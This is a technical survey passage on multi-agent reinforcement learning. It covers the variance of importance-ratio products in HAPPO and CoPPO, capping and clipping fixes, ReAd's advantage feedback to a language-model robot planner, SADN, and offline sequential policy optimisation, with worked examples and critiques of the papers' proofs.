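Each ratio averages 1 under the old policy, so their product W also averages 1. The mean square of W is the product of the individual mean squares. If an agent changes its probabilities from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4, its ratio has a mean square of (1.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 1.25. With 16 such agents, the mean square of W is 1.25¹⁶ ≈ 35.5. The growth depends heavily on the size of the updates. If the ratios are only 1.2 and 0.8, the mean square with 16 agents is about 1.9.

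Le and Ta construct a game in which the updates reinforce one another. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, at first with equal probability, and the reward is +1 if at least half of them choose 1 and −1 otherwise. The constant C that scales the KL penalty is 3/2. Suppose all agents learn from the same sampled joint action, with an advantage of +1. The first agent raises the probability of the action it took from 0.5 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. The second agent's advantage is therefore 1.5, and it raises the probability of its own action from 0.5 to 0.81. The third agent reaches 0.87, and the fourth starts with an advantage of 4.2.

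Le and Ta prove that the expected product under the new policies is at least 1.5ᵐ⁻¹/2 for the agent in position m. Their proof assumes success and failure are equally likely, but a tie counts as success, so the exact constant is wrong for small teams. The growth is still exponential because each update enlarges the next.

Le and Ta also measured the variance in HAPPO's training runs, scaled so that it was 1 for the first agent. The largest values for later agents were between about 10 and 100 on tasks with six or eight agents, and about 10⁶ on the humanoid with 17 agents, which corresponds to a factor of 2.4 for each predecessor. Le and Ta note that high variance does not always make training unstable. HAPPO also randomizes the order of the agents, which spreads the noisy last positions over all of them.

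### Capping the product at 1

Le and Ta fix this by replacing W with min(W, 1). An agent's advantage then never exceeds the joint advantage in absolute value, so its mean square cannot grow along the order. Applying this to HAPPO and HATRPO gives clip-HAPPO and clip-HATRPO, which need no extra settings.

The cap biases the estimate because it lowers ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves ratios below 1 unchanged. In the two-agent game, agent 1's ratio for L drops from 1.5 to 1, while its ratio for R stays at 0.5. The products in the last column of the earlier table become 5, 3, −1.5 and −0.5, and the estimate of L₂ falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

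The bias can reverse an update. Suppose agent 1 raises its probability of L from 0.3 to 0.35. Agent 2 should now prefer L, which earns 0.35 · 8 = 2.8 on average, against 0.65 · 4 = 2.6 for R. The cap ignores the increase for L but keeps the decrease for R, so the estimate for L is only 0.3 · 8 = 2.4, below the 2.6 for R, and agent 2 moves towards R. Without any reweighting, as in MAPPO, the estimates would favour R by more, at 2.4 for L and 2.8 for R.

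Such errors shrink as the policies change less. Le and Ta's improvement bound has an extra term that adds up the products of different agents' changes, so halving all the changes cuts it to a quarter. They also state that after K rounds of updates, a policy drawn at random from all the rounds is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than

O(ε̄ √(n log m) / ((1 − γ)√K))

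by changing only its own policy. Here m is the number of actions per agent and ε̄ is the largest advantage under any policy. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many rounds.

The proof supports a somewhat weaker claim because it bounds the average gain from switching to one fixed policy in all K rounds, while the best alternative may differ from round to round. It also assumes exact advantages, so the evidence that lower variance speeds up learning comes from experiments rather than the proof.

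Le and Ta tested the methods on nine Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, three very hard SMAC maps and three simple particle tasks, with at least three runs each and a separate network for each agent. On MuJoCo, clip-HAPPO did best overall, with the clearest gains on the walker and a swimmer with many joints. clip-HATRPO beat HATRPO on every MuJoCo and SMAC task. On SMAC, clip-HAPPO was best on two of the three maps. On the third, 27m_vs_30m, clip-HAPPO avoided HAPPO's instability, but MAPPO, which uses no such products, did slightly better than both. The methods hardly differed on the particle tasks, which have at most three agents.

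Noise should matter more when there is less data per update. When Le and Ta ran 10 copies of the simulator in parallel instead of 20, clip-HAPPO did better than HAPPO on five of six MuJoCo tasks. With 5 copies, it did better on four. They report that neither method learned much with only one or two copies. The variance of clip-HAPPO's advantages stayed around 1, which confirms that the cap works. The evidence that the cap also improves results is weaker because there were few runs.

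A cap of 1 may be too strict when the variance is moderate. Le and Ta suggest a looser cap for later agents, partly because large updates can sometimes help a team explore.

### The order and size of the updates

Kuba and colleagues found that a fixed update order made HATRPO worse on two MuJoCo tasks, especially the one with six agents. This agreed with their convergence proof, which requires a random order. Le and Ta found little difference between fixed and random orders for HAPPO and clip-HAPPO on the walker with six agents and the humanoid with 17. Their proof also covers a fixed order. The experiments used different algorithms, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

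Other methods choose the order deliberately. A2PO uses a partly greedy rule to speed up learning. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, also change how far each agent's policy may move. They divide one total KL limit among the agents, whereas HATRPO gives every agent the same limit, even if one has much to gain and another almost nothing.

Their greedy version, HATRPO-G, repeatedly picks the agent with the highest predicted gain per unit of KL divergence, updates it and subtracts its divergence from the budget. HATRPO-W divides the budget by constrained optimisation. In an illustrative game, the reward has a lower and a higher peak, and two agents start near the lower one. HATRPO stays there, while both new versions give agent 1 a larger step and reach the higher peak. Shek and colleagues report that, across their benchmarks, each version improved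 on HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%, and that HATRPO-W varied less.

### Double clipping in CoPPO

Reweighting can also be combined with simultaneous updates. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) proposed CoPPO, in which every agent's objective contains the current ratios of all its teammates. *FP3O* (2023) points out that in HAPPO and A2PO, the number of ratios in an agent's product, including the agent's own, rises from 1 for the first agent updated to n for the last, while in CoPPO it is always n.

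CoPPO multiplies each agent's counterfactual advantage by the product of its teammates' probability ratios. The advantage depends on what the teammates did, so it is less relevant if their actions have since become less likely. In that case the product is below 1 and the agent takes a smaller step. If their actions have become more likely, the product is above 1 and the step is larger. All agents take several gradient steps on the same data, and the ratios change with each step.

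Wu and colleagues recognise that the product makes this estimate noisy. They prove that its variance is at least the product of the individual variances and conclude that it grows at least exponentially with the number of agents. The bound alone does not prove this, because it shrinks as agents are added if the individual variances are below 1. But for independent agents, the exact variance is the product of (1 + variance) over the teammates, minus 1, which does grow exponentially if the individual variances stay above some fixed positive value.

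The product of the teammates' ratios causes a second problem when PPO clips it together with the agent's own ratio. Suppose the clipping limit is 1.2 and the product is already 1.19. An agent with a positive advantage can then raise its own ratio by less than 1% before clipping removes the gradient. Agents whose policies change quickly can therefore keep others from learning.

CoPPO therefore clips twice, first limiting the product of the teammates' ratios to a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.1, then multiplying it by the agent's own ratio and clipping the result to a wider range. With an outer limit of 1.2, the agent's own ratio can always reach at least 1.2/1.1 ≈ 1.09. In tests on a matrix game and on SMAC, an intermediate inner limit worked best. Clipping the product of the teammates' ratios worked better than clipping each ratio separately.

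Like Le and Ta's cap, the inner clip trades accuracy for lower variance. Suppose again that agent 1 has raised its probability of L from 1/2 to 3/4, and consider the average signal for agent 2's L. With the counterfactual advantages of +4 and −2, the different weights give:

| Weight on agent 1's actions | If agent 1 played L | If agent 1 played R | Average signal for agent 2's L |
|---|---|---|---|
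| None | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Inner clip to 0.9–1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Cap at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Full ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Wu and colleagues tested CoPPO on a game with four agents and nine actions. The team gets 50 if all four choose the same action, −50 if exactly three do and −40 otherwise. When one agent deviates from an agreed action, the −50 can drive the other three away from that action too. CoPPO gave those three agents smaller signals than COMA, MAPPO and another policy-gradient method did, and it earned the highest average reward over 100 runs. Wu and colleagues describe CoPPO as competitive with MAPPO on SMAC.

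Le and Ta later compared the methods on three SMAC maps, using one network shared by all agents. CoPPO with its recommended settings failed to learn on 6h_vs_8z, and some HAPPO runs failed on MMM2. clip-HAPPO was the most stable. Noisy updates do more damage when agents share a network, because one agent's bad update changes the policies of all the others.

### Policies that respond to earlier actions

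The ratios are necessary because an independent agent has to choose one policy for all the actions its predecessors might take. Whether agent 2 should play L depends on how often agent 1 plays L, so the data need new weights when agent 1's policy changes. If agent 2 could see agent 1's action, it could learn to answer L with L and R with R, which is right however often agent 1 plays each action.

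The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) of Wen and colleagues uses such policies. Each agent's importance ratio compares its new and old probabilities given the actions its predecessors took, and the objective does not multiply this ratio by the predecessors' ratios. The recorded data already contain the predecessors' actions, so MAT can update all agents in parallel, whereas HAPPO must update them one at a time.

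During execution, however, MAT has to generate the actions one after another, and its network receives the observations of all agents. It therefore gives up decentralised execution. Wen and colleagues also tested MAT-Dec, which keeps MAT's network for the critic but gives each agent a decentralised policy. Here are some of their SMAC win rates in percent:

| Map | Agents | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | HAPPO |
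|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 73.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 82.8 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 77.5 |
| 25m | 25 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 0.0 |

Wen and colleagues attribute HAPPO's failure on 25m to its separate networks. The 25 marines are interchangeable, so a shared network gets 25 times as many examples as each separate network would. The variance of the ratios is probably another cause on the largest maps, since Le and Ta removed HAPPO's instability on 27m_vs_30m by adding a cap, without sharing a network. But variance is a less likely explanation for the 0% on 6h_vs_8z, which has only six agents.

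MAT's lead over MAPPO does not isolate the benefit of avoiding the ratios either, because MAPPO doesn't multiply ratios across agents and MAT's agents have more information when they act. The comparison with MAT-Dec comes closer to isolating it. With decentralised policies, MAT scores 5 to 13 percentage points lower on five of these six maps and no lower on 10m_vs_11m.

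## Fitting the values of agent subsets directly from data

Importance ratios recover local advantages from a joint one, but the product of these ratios can become very noisy in a large team. The alternative is to learn the subset action-values directly and subtract one from another. Zhang and colleagues do this in ReAd (Reinforced Advantage feedback), their method for scoring the plans that a language model writes for a team of robots. ReAd trains a critic on recorded play and puts the critic's scores into the language model's prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

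### Regression on observed returns

Each training record contains a state, a joint action and the discounted return R that the team went on to collect. To learn the value of some agents' actions x, the algorithm leaves everyone else's actions out of the critic's input and minimises the average of

[R − Q̂(s, x)]².

Among records with the same s and x, the best prediction is their mean return. For any fixed prediction c,

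E[(R − c)²] = Var(R) + (E[R] − c)²,

and only the last term depends on c. The omitted actions y still influenced the returns, so the mean is

E[R | s, x] = Σ P(y | s, x) Q(s, x, y), summed over all y,

where P(y | s, x) is the share of these records in which the teammates took actions y. This is the subset action-value. The algorithm never has to compute the sum or know the teammates' probabilities, because the data already contain their actions in the right proportions.

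Suppose the records from the two-agent game contain each joint action once. Agent 1's L appears with returns of 8 and 0, so the best prediction is their mean, 4, which has a total squared error of 32, compared with 34 for a prediction of 5. With no actions in the input, the best prediction is the mean of all four returns, 3. With both actions, it is the return for that joint action. Subtracting these values gives the same local advantages as before.

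Each record provides one training example for every subset of agents, which is 4 examples for two agents, 8 for three, and 131,072 for 17. The published algorithm loops over all ordered subsets, which is more than necessary because a subset's value does not depend on the order of its members. A planner that always goes through the agents in the same order needs only the values for no agents, the first agent, the first two, and so on, which is 18 subsets for 17 agents.

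Exact states rarely recur in a realistic task, so the critic has to generalise. In ReAd, a frozen language model, BERT, turns descriptions of the robots and their actions into vectors. A small network with one hidden layer then predicts the value from these vectors and the simulator's variables. The critics needed about 60 recorded episodes for the sandwich-making tasks and 1,400 for the hardest sweeping task.

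### Getting V from a waiting action

ReAd has two versions. ReAd-S scores one robot's action at a time, and ReAd-J scores the plan for the whole team. ReAd-J's critic receives a single vector for the whole joint action, so it has no natural way to leave robots out, and ReAd-J must obtain V another way.

Zhang and colleagues use the fact that every robot can wait. Let w be the joint action in which all of them do. If nothing changes and no reward comes, the next state is s again, and

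Q(s, w) = r(s, w) + γV(s′) = 0 + γV(s).

Hence V(s) = Q(s, w)/γ, and the joint advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, w)/γ.

If waiting does have consequences, the estimate of V is wrong by

Q(s, w)/γ − V(s) = r(s, w)/γ + V(s′) − V(s).

With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 for waiting in an otherwise unchanged world, V is too low by 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. Every joint advantage is then too high by the same amount. The ranking of plans stays the same, but a plan with a true advantage of −0.05 is scored +0.06 and passes a threshold of zero.

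A different error arises when the environment changes without the agents acting. In Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen that Zhang and colleagues use as a test, soup keeps cooking while the agents stand still. Suppose the team will receive a reward of 1 in three steps and can do nothing useful until the soup is ready. V is 0.9³ = 0.729, and one step of waiting leads to a state worth 0.81. The formula takes 0.81 as the value of the present state, so it gives waiting a score of 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081, although waiting is the right plan. The formula gives joint waiting a negative score whenever Q(s, w) is positive. This is correct in a static world, where waiting only delays the reward, but wrong here, because the soup cooks while the agents wait.

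The identity also fails when there is a time limit. Suppose one step remains and the team is certain to earn 1 on it, so V is 1. Waiting would earn 0, so the formula gives V = 0 and an advantage of 1 for the usual action instead of 0.

The critic may also have few examples of the one action on which all its advantages depend, because a competent planner seldom tells every robot to wait. V is the mean return from a state, so every record from that state helps to estimate it. Fitting V to the same returns would take little extra computation and avoid all these errors.

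### Correlated plans and added data

When a language model writes the whole team's plan at once, the robots' actions are correlated. The regression then averages over the teammates' actions in the records that contain x. The decomposition lemma still holds, because this is the conditional definition it requires for correlated policies. But if half the records from the two-agent game are (L,L) and half are (R,R), whichever agent the critic scores first gets the whole joint advantage, as in the earlier example where agent 2 copies agent 1.

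Such records also contain no example of (L,R), so the critic can only extrapolate its value. This matters for ReAd-S, where the planner chooses agent 2's action separately after agent 1's L. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend collecting data with a planner that writes joint plans.

To add data that ordinary play would not produce, they also sometimes put the simulator into a state that the planner would not reach and run the planner from there. In principle this is harmless, because it changes how often a state appears in the data but not the average return from that state under the planner's policy.

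Adding another policy's actions, by contrast, makes the critic evaluate the mixture, so a positive advantage means that a plan does better than the mixture's average. For example, adding four expert rounds of (L,L) to the four original rounds of the two-agent game raises the mean return from 3 to 5.5. The advantage of (R,R) therefore falls from +1 to −1.5, although the planner has not changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the hardest sweeping task with data from the language model, a human expert and an equal mix of the two. ReAd-J succeeded in 80% of runs with the language model's data, 70% with the expert's and 60% with the mix. ReAd-S succeeded in 80%, 50% and 70%, in the same order. The data percentages in their table appear to be swapped, because the runs labelled as using only expert data match the main results, which used the language model's data. They suggest that mixed data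 made the returns more variable and that the expert visited too few states. Each setting had ten runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points is one run.

### Sending plans back for revision

ReAd-S applies the robot-by-robot threshold test described earlier and adds each rejected action and its score to the prompt. In ReAd-J, the planner generates actions for all robots at once, and the critic accepts or rejects the complete plan based on its joint advantage. Both versions also explicitly prompt the planner for the action with the highest advantage. The robots move only after the plan passes, so a rejected proposal uses a query but no environment step.

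The two tests can give different results. In the two-agent game with a threshold of zero, suppose the planner first proposes R for both agents. ReAd-J accepts because the joint advantage is +1, and the team gets 4. ReAd-S rejects agent 1's R, which scores −1. If the planner then tries L for agent 1, it passes with +1. Agent 2's R now scores −4 and fails, its L passes with +4, and the team gets 8. The joint score also does not show the planner which agent's action to change.

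The published algorithms halve the threshold with each retry and never reset it. After a few rejections, the test checks little more than whether the score is positive.

Zhang and colleagues derive this procedure from advantage-weighted regression, a single-agent method from 2019. That method looks for a policy with a high expected advantage that stays close to an old policy μ. The solution is the exponentially weighted policy that Zhang and colleagues split among the agents:

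π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β)

To train a policy with this formula, the algorithm imitates recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/β). Zhang and colleagues could not retrain the planner in the experiments, GPT-4-Turbo, this way because it is a closed model, so they replace the weights with a filter that keeps only actions with a positive advantage. If the planner's retries were independent draws from μ, prompting it until an action passes the filter would sample exactly from the filtered policy.

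They justify the filter as the limit of the exponential weights for small β, which is only partly correct. Negative advantages do get a weight of zero in the limit, but the best action also gets far more weight than the other good ones. With β = 0.5, an action with an advantage of +4 already has about 400 times the weight of one with +1. The performance difference lemma gives a sounder justification, since a policy that takes only actions with positive advantages has a higher return than the old one. This requires exact advantages and at least one action that passes the filter in every state. If all actions in a state are equally good, they all have an advantage of zero and none exceeds a positive threshold.

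### Results with robots and in the kitchen

DV-RoCoBench, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from an existing benchmark, contains three kinds of task for simulated robot arms. Two arms sweep cubes of given colours into a dustpan and empty it, two arms stack a sandwich from ingredients that only one of them can reach, and three arms pass cubes along a row of panels. Each run lasts at most 15 steps.

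The closest comparison for ReAd-S is RoCo, in which the planner also goes robot by robot but learns from the simulator whether a plan worked. ReAd-J's counterparts write joint plans, and ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, is one of the stronger ones. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of steps and the average number of queries to the language model:

| Method | Sweeping, six target cubes | Sandwich, nine ingredients | Sorting, fourth level of five |
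|---|---|---|---|
| RoCo | 60%, 14.7, 41.8 | 50%, 13.1, 43.1 | 100%, 6.4, 24.8 |
| ReAd-S | 80%, 14.0, 31.4 | 100%, 11.1, 27.9 | 100%, 3.7, 21.6 |
| ReAct | 40%, 14.9, 15.2 | 60%, 12.5, 16.7 | 80%, 6.1, 24.0 |
| ReAd-J | 80%, 13.4, 16.4 | 100%, 10.0, 10.8 | 100%, 4.3, 18.8 |

The methods differ little on the easiest levels. On the harder ones, both versions of ReAd succeed at least as often as their counterparts and take fewer steps. The sandwich result is the clearest, with ten successes in ten runs compared with five or six for the counterparts.

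ReAd-S and ReAd-J have the same success rates on these tasks, so local scores show no benefit over joint ones here. ReAd-J needs fewer queries, mainly because one query covers the whole team. On the sweeping task, ReAd-S needs at least 28 queries for two robots to take 14 steps, and it uses about three more for revisions. ReAd-J also uses about three queries for revisions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advantage type, because ReAd-J's prompts describe the whole state and ReAd-S's describe only part of it.

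When Zhang and colleagues removed the revisions but kept the scores in the prompt, success on the sweeping task fell from 80% to 60% for both versions, a difference of two runs out of ten. The effect was larger in a test with disruptions, where the simulator reset everything after three steps of a seven-ingredient sandwich task without notifying the planner. ReAd-S still finished every run, while RoCo finished none. A version of RoCo that received a description of the reset finished half. The critic scores actions in the present state, so an outdated history does not affect its scores.

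In Overcooked-AI, ReAd-J delivered a soup within the time limit in 40% of runs in one kitchen and 30% in the other, while none of its four competitors ever did. But ReAd-J's critics learned from a human expert's play, using 128 episodes for the first kitchen and 2,048 for the second. The competitors had no such data, so the results could reflect the expert's knowledge as much as the use of advantages. Zhang and colleagues left ReAd-S out of these tests because of its cost.

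The method's token use also includes collecting data for the critic. On DV-RoCoBench, ReAd-J used 6 million tokens for planning and 7 million for data collection, slightly more in total than ReAct's 11 million. ReAd-S used 16 million, compared with RoCo's 24 million. The figure for data collection seems low. ReAd-J's 140 test runs used about 43,000 tokens each, and at that rate 7 million tokens would be enough for about 160 episodes, but the critics for the sweeping task alone used about 2,400 episodes.

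### Learning the terms of the decomposition

ReAd learns values and subtracts them, whereas Lu, Xue and colleagues (2025) learn the differences directly in *Sequential Multi-Agent Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. Each of their agents adjusts one setting of an optimisation algorithm while the algorithm runs. Some settings depend on others, as the right size for a search step depends on the kind of step, so the agents choose in order and each sees the earlier choices.

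In SADN (sequential advantage decomposition network), each agent has a network that estimates its sequential advantage Aᵢ(s, a₁, …, aᵢ). By the decomposition lemma, the outputs should add up to the joint advantage, so training moves their sum towards the TD error. The gradient of this shared error adjusts all the networks at once, without a separate target for each agent. Each agent then picks the action with the largest sequential advantage.

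Lu and colleagues prove that these separate choices produce the best joint action if each network represents the true advantage and later agents respond optimally. In the two-agent game, agent 1's L is then worth 8 and its R is worth 4, however rarely agent 2 has played L. This removes the problem of both agents settling on R because neither expects the other to play L.

However, a correct sum does not guarantee correct terms. If both agents choose as well as possible, V is 8 and the joint advantages are the rewards minus 8. At least two sets of terms fit them exactly, here with agent 1's term first:

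| Joint action | Joint advantage | True terms | Another exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L,L) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −4 and +4 |
| (L,R) | −8 | 0 and −8 | −4 and −4 |
| (R,L) | −8 | −4 and −4 | 0 and −8 |
| (R,R) | −4 | −4 and 0 | 0 and −4 |

With the second set, agent 1 prefers R, agent 2's best reply is also R, and the team gets 4. Dueling networks have the same ambiguity. Subtracting each agent's largest advantage from its network's outputs would remove the ambiguity, but Lu and colleagues don't describe doing this.

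The method still works well in their experiments. They used it to tune four settings, with 128 possible combinations, of MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several conflicting goals. They tested it on eight problems, each in versions with 6, 9 and 12 variables. Among nine methods, SADN had the best average rank for each number of variables, at 1.75, 2.5 and 2.5. MAPPO's ranks were 2.0, 3.1 and 3.6, although its agents do not see one another's choices. On the three problems used for training, SADN was significantly better than MAPPO in eight of nine versions. On the five new problems, it was better in five versions, worse in four and about equal in six.

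SADN must be given an order for the agents, and Lu and colleagues use the order in which the settings take effect in the program. When they reversed it, SADN's average rank in a second comparison worsened from between 2 and 2.5 to between 5.25 and 5.6. In the reversed order, the agent that picks the step size has to guess which kind of step will be chosen after it.

### Updating policies from a fixed dataset

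ReAd's critic learns from recorded play, but its planner still chooses the actions. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin et al., 2024) trains the policies themselves, using only a fixed dataset. The risk is that agents combine actions that are each common in the data but never occur together, so the result is unknown.

They illustrate it with a one-step game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 1 if the choices differ, 0 for (A,A) and −2 for (B,B). Suppose the data contain (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A) equally often. Whenever an agent chose B in these data, its partner chose A, so the team got 1. When an agent chose A, the team got 0.5 on average. B therefore looks better to each agent, but if both choose it, the team gets −2.

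Their method, InSPO (in-sample sequential policy optimisation), updates the agents one after another. Agent i's value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) averages the joint action-value over the new policies of agents that have already updated and the old policies of the rest. The agent maximises this value minus α times the KL divergence from μᵢ, the policy that produced its actions in the data. The solution has the same form as in advantage-weighted regression:

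πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ μᵢ(aᵢ | s) exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)/α)

Each agent learns this policy by imitating its recorded actions with exponential weights. Actions absent from the data get no weight. The joint policy is the product of these policies because each Qᵢ averages over the preceding agents' actions and the normalising constant depends only on the state.

The practical version uses one value network per agent, which takes only that agent's action, instead of a critic for every subset. It accounts for the teammates' changed policies by resampling the records in proportion to their importance ratios, then fits each network by regression. In the example, once agent 1 always plays B, only the record (B,A) has any weight, so agent 2 learns to play A and the team gets 1.

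The ratios cause the same problem as in HAPPO, so InSPO replaces the product of the teammates' ratios with their geometric mean. For example, ratios of 2, 2 and 2 give 2 instead of 8. This keeps the weights moderate but adds some bias.

Staying close to the data also has a cost if the data come from a mediocre policy. In a second game, two agents get 5 for (A,A), 10 for (B,B), 20 for (C,C) and −20 for any mismatch. In the data, each agent plays A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against such a partner, A earns 0 on average and C earns −16. InSPO therefore adds a bonus, with weight β, for policies that are more random. The update becomes

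πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ μᵢ(aᵢ | s)^(α/(α+β)) · exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)/(α+β)),

so a large β weakens the pull of actions that are common in the data. If the bonus keeps both policies close to uniform at first, C becomes the best choice, at −6.7 on average against −11.7 for A. The agents can then settle on (C,C) as the bonus decays. Nothing guarantees that the best joint action also does well against a random partner in other games.

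Liu and colleagues prove that each round of updates improves the regularised objective or leaves it unchanged, and that the policies converge to a point where no agent can improve the objective by changing only its own policy. One step of their proof assumes without justification that updating the agents in turn produces the best possible joint policy. The improvement result holds without that step, because every agent can keep its old policy.

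InSPO earned the maximum in both games. In the first, a version that updated all agents at once failed. In the second, InSPO reached 20, while four other offline methods and InSPO without the bonus ended at 5. Its lead nearly disappeared on StarCraft II, where it won an average of 55% of games over 16 datasets from four maps, compared with 54% for CFCQL, a method based on value decomposition. Liu and colleagues point out that the agents' goals are nearly identical there, which suits value decomposition. Updating the agents in turn also took longer. Training on the 6h_vs_8z map took 2.25 hours, compared with 0.75 for CFCQL.
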